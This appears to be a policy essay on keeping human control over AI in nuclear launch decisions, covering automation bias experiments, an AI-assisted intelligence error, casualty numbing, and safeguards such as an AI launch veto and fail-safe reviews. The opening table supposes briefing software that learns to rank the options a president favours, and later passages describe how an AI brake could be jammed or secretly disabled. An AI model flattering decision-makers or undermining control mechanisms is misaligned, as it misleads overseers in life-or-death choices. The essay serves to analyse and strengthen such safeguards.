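| Tracking immediate intentions | The president asks for a limited strike and gets one | The software misunderstands "limited" |
| Tracking deeper aims | The briefing also serves the president's wish to avoid a nuclear war | It lists five strikes but leaves out waiting or telephoning the enemy's leader |
| Tracking good reasons | It includes evidence against what an angry president wants to do | It has learned which options the president likes and puts them first |
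| Tracing | Someone on the call understands both the software's limits and the stakes | The engineers understand the software and the president understands the stakes, but nobody on the call understands both |

The tracing condition as written is too weak for a launch decision, because an engineer who takes no part in the decision could satisfy it. The president, or an adviser on the call, needs to know enough about the software to question its output.

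Neither condition requires a person to act just before the weapons fire. A supporter of automatic retaliation could therefore claim to meet both, if the machine responded to the right reasons and its makers understood it. Such a machine would be very hard to build, since it would have to recognize, for example, that the attack was an accident or that the enemy had surrendered. Still, because the conditions could be met without a person choosing, they cannot replace a rule that a person must choose, though they help to judge whether that choice is worth having.

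*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out that it is also unclear whether Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought control was all-or-nothing. If it comes in degrees, a government has to decide how much is enough. Too little could leave nobody at the top who can fairly be held responsible for a launch. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that when the people operating a system are not at fault, responsibility may pass to designers who failed to understand it. A president misled by a system's hidden flaw might therefore be largely blameless for a strike, even though only the president could have ordered it.

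### How readily people follow AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it in about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their first answer.

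After AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer was sometimes correct, so these figures measure reliance on AI more than error.

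Participants who had failed every practice round changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores. This is worrying if leaders behave similarly, because American presidents have rarely taken part in nuclear exercises and may have had little practice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

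| | Public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 702 | 236 |
| Rounds with AI advice in which participants switched to a wrong answer | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The percentages in the middle row are lower because they include rounds in which the AI was right. Cadets were also better at the task, but the estimates in the last row account for this. The results suggest that training can reduce automation bias, although the cadets took the survey three years later, when people were more used to AI.

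Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time. This probably exaggerates people's distrust of AI, because the figure seems to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer was already right and didn't need to change. The paper's count of 516 rounds with AI advice is close to the total of about 524 expected from 236 cadets with five easier rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of them.

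Neither experiment resembles a nuclear crisis, and neither tested whether people overlook a danger the AI failed to report. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer might therefore find it especially hard to doubt a warning system that had been right for twenty years.

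People also make fatal mistakes by ignoring machines. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003, by contrast, two accidents involving Patriot missiles killed three people, partly because the automated identification system made errors and people habitually relied on its automatic settings. A human check works only if people can tell when to trust the machine.

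Kahn and colleagues also question the best-known example of rubber-stamping. They think early reports that Israeli personnel had only seconds to check Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and that the program's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, people made a real decision, but it was a general policy set before they knew who the targets would be.

#### A report about a Chinese ship

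A recent case shows how an error can spread through a chain of human decisions. During the war with Iran in spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). American forces prepared to intercept the ship. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) explains that an analyst had misidentified the cargo in a report prepared with the help of AI. Officials found the mistake shortly before the operation (Mehta, 2026, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*).

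The story comes from four anonymous sources, and it is unclear how much of the error was the AI's and how much the analyst's. The human check worked, but people had time to discover the mistake and stop the operation. A president deciding whether to launch on warning would have only minutes.

### Accurate numbers and numb feelings

Even an accurate briefing can lead to a poor decision. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin describe a survey experiment on psychic numbing to large death tolls. Participants imagined a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on a large city would end it sooner and prevent further American troop deaths. Some read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million. Later, participants saw both strikes side by side.

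| Choice offered | Support for a nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| A strike killing 100,000, or continuing the ground war | 31.6% |
| A strike killing 2 million, or continuing the ground war | 27.6% |
| Both strikes, or continuing the ground war | 40% in total, including 5.1% for the strike killing 2 million |

Support fell by only four percentage points when the strike would kill twenty times as many people. When people saw both strikes together, they were far less willing to choose the larger one, but overall support for a nuclear attack rose. Preferring the strike that kills fewer people is reasonable, but adding a worse option gave nobody a better reason to choose a nuclear strike over the ground war.

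*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), the paper behind these figures, surveyed nearly 3,000 Americans in all. It reports that even people who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the predicted number of American deaths rose. The Nuclear Threat Initiative attributes part of the result to in-group bias, the tendency to value the lives of one's own group more.

The experiment did not involve AI, and members of the public may not choose as presidents would. Slovic and Lin's point about AI is an inference, but a plausible one. AI can send leaders more warnings, images and reports than they can digest, while leaders focused on the urgent aim of saving troops or stopping an attack overlook slower disasters such as famine. Software that writes the list of options can also make a terrible strike look moderate by placing it beside a worse one. Slovic and Lin warn that the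 Pentagon's current effort to give presidents more nuclear options could make nuclear use more likely.

More accurate casualty estimates would not solve this problem, since the participants already had clear figures. A better briefing might always begin with the option of not launching, and describe the people in the target area as well as counting them. AI could help write that briefing, but its designers would have to want the president to hesitate.

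### What would make the choice real

#### A required human act

The simplest safeguard is to require a person to act before any launch, which rules out systems that launch unless somebody stops them. But a person can press a button without judging anything. A stronger rule would require the president to tell an adviser what evidence there was of an attack and why waiting would be worse. This would take perhaps a minute and would at least show if the president had no answer.

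#### Independent information

The president also needs evidence that did not pass through the same software. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warning arrives when the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000. Each source reports an attack 99 percent of the time when there is one and 1 percent of the time when there is not.

After one such report, the chance that the attack is real is about 9 percent. After two independent reports, it is about 91 percent. But if both reports come from the same model's reading of the same data, the chance is still about 9 percent. A president might hear an intelligence summary, a prediction and a list of options that all assume an attack, and mistake one confirmation for three.

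Governments can reduce this danger by letting some officers see the raw sensor data, as American command posts did in 1979, and by having them form a judgment before they see the AI's assessment. These steps take money and time, and using different models may not prevent shared errors if the models were trained on similar data.

#### Disclosure of AI's part

Leaders should know which parts of a briefing came from AI. They would soon learn very little from a label that read only "AI contributed." In March 2026 the head of STRATCOM said that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). A useful label would show which claims came from AI, how well engineers had tested the software for that task, and whether a person had checked the result.

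The West Point experiment partly supports this. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Young people from the general public hardly responded to the information about testing. Such information may therefore help only those who have learned to use it, which is another reason for presidents to practise.

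#### More time

Extra time makes the other safeguards possible, because people need it to compare sources and question advisers. Ending launch on warning would provide the most time, because the president could wait to see whether warheads landed and then decide based on evidence of the damage.

A country that waits might lose its land-based missiles, and it would need submarines, communications and a lawful decision-maker that could survive an attack. A government that lacks these, or fears losing them, has a serious reason to keep the option of firing early, but it should admit that the human decision is weak in that case. Waiting also helps less if staff use the extra time to add more AI-generated material.

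#### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that its proposed independent reviews, called fail-safe reviews, may no longer be able to assume, for example, that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. The people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand AI, so a good review team would need both kinds of expert.

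Such a team could test the human check directly by giving officers a false AI summary in an exercise and counting how many noticed. But the Pentagon wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their release, so a review every few years might examine software that the military had already replaced. Reviewers would need the power to require a new test after a major change, and they would need to report to someone outside the command they were reviewing.

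### An AI that can block a launch but never order one

In one design, AI could block a launch but not start one. A launch would need both the president's order and an electronic code from the AI. If the AI wrongly released its code, the country would be no worse protected than it is now, as long as the president remained equally careful.

The president might come to approve every warning, trusting the AI to catch mistakes. In the earlier example with invented figures, requiring a leader and an AI to agree cut mistaken launches from 10 percent of false warnings to 0.1 percent. If the president approved every warning, the figure would rise to the AI's own error rate of 1 percent. That is still better than 10 percent, but there would be no human check if an enemy or a software fault misled the AI.

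The brake could fail in other ways:

- An enemy could blind the satellites before attacking, so that the AI found no confirmation and blocked a justified response.
- A hacker could jam the brake on, or secretly disable it.
- A president could avoid a check on incoming missiles by calling the order a first strike, since there would be no warning for the AI to assess.
- Officials could remove the brake in a crisis, when they most needed it.

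Designers could deal with the first problem by making the block expire once there was good evidence of nuclear explosions on the country's territory. The country might lose its land-based missiles while it waited, but its submarines could still respond. For launches on warning, this would work much like a rule against firing before the enemy's warheads arrived. A simple program that required both satellites and radar to confirm an attack might achieve much of the same effect, and engineers could test it more easily than a neural network.

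An AI veto does not delegate the decision to launch, but if humans could not override it, a machine could decide that the country would not retaliate. People who object to machines deciding to kill have less reason to object to this, though blocking a response might leave the enemy with weapons for another attack. People who think only an elected leader has the right to make such an important choice would still object. And if presidents came to see the lack of a veto as proof that a launch was right, the AI would have more influence than its designers intended.

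An override solves part of this problem. If the president could cancel the AI's block alone, it would be little more than a warning. If cancelling it required a second official's consent, the AI would decide only whether a launch needed one person's agreement or two. This would preserve most of the protection and leave the final choice with people, but the second official would have to be alive, reachable and free to refuse.

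### What a rival could check

Countries can count missile silos from space, but they cannot see who or what controls the launch order. Even if inspectors examined a copy of the software, the owner could install a different version the next day. Governments would also be unwilling to show the real code.

Physical arrangements are easier to verify. If a country stored its warheads away from its missiles, inspectors could confirm that it could not launch a nuclear strike with them within minutes. This would give people more time to decide, though it would not prove that a human would make the decision. Exercises, published doctrine and spies could provide further clues. It would be much harder to discover how far a rival's leaders depended on AI advice, since even their own government might not know.

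Governments have hardly begun to discuss these problems. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) says there are no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms for keeping humans in control. It proposes a commitment by the major nuclear powers, ideally a binding one, and technical talks on "firebreaks", automated barriers that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Rivals would find a firebreak as hard to inspect as any other software, but they could still exchange ideas for building one.

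### Why a simple pledge may still be worth having

A pledge can be useful even if nobody can fully verify it. A state that secretly automated its launch decision would gain little deterrence, because an enemy has to know about an automatic threat to fear it. If the state revealed the system to frighten its enemies, it would also reveal that it had broken its pledge. This makes cheating less attractive than it is under many arms control agreements, although leaders might still build a secret system to reassure themselves that their country would retaliate.

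Messmer suggests extending the Biden-Xi statement to all nuclear-armed states, or having leaders make separate declarations if they cannot agree on a joint one. Separate declarations need no negotiation or inspectors. They would also give legislators and officers a public standard to cite if someone later proposed an automatic system.

Leaders may mistake the promise for the whole solution. A government could keep the promise and still give the president a misleading briefing with three minutes to read it. That risk is a reason to add safeguards, but not to delay the promise until they are ready. Designing good briefings and reviews may take years, whereas a leader can promise today that no machine will have the power to order a launch.
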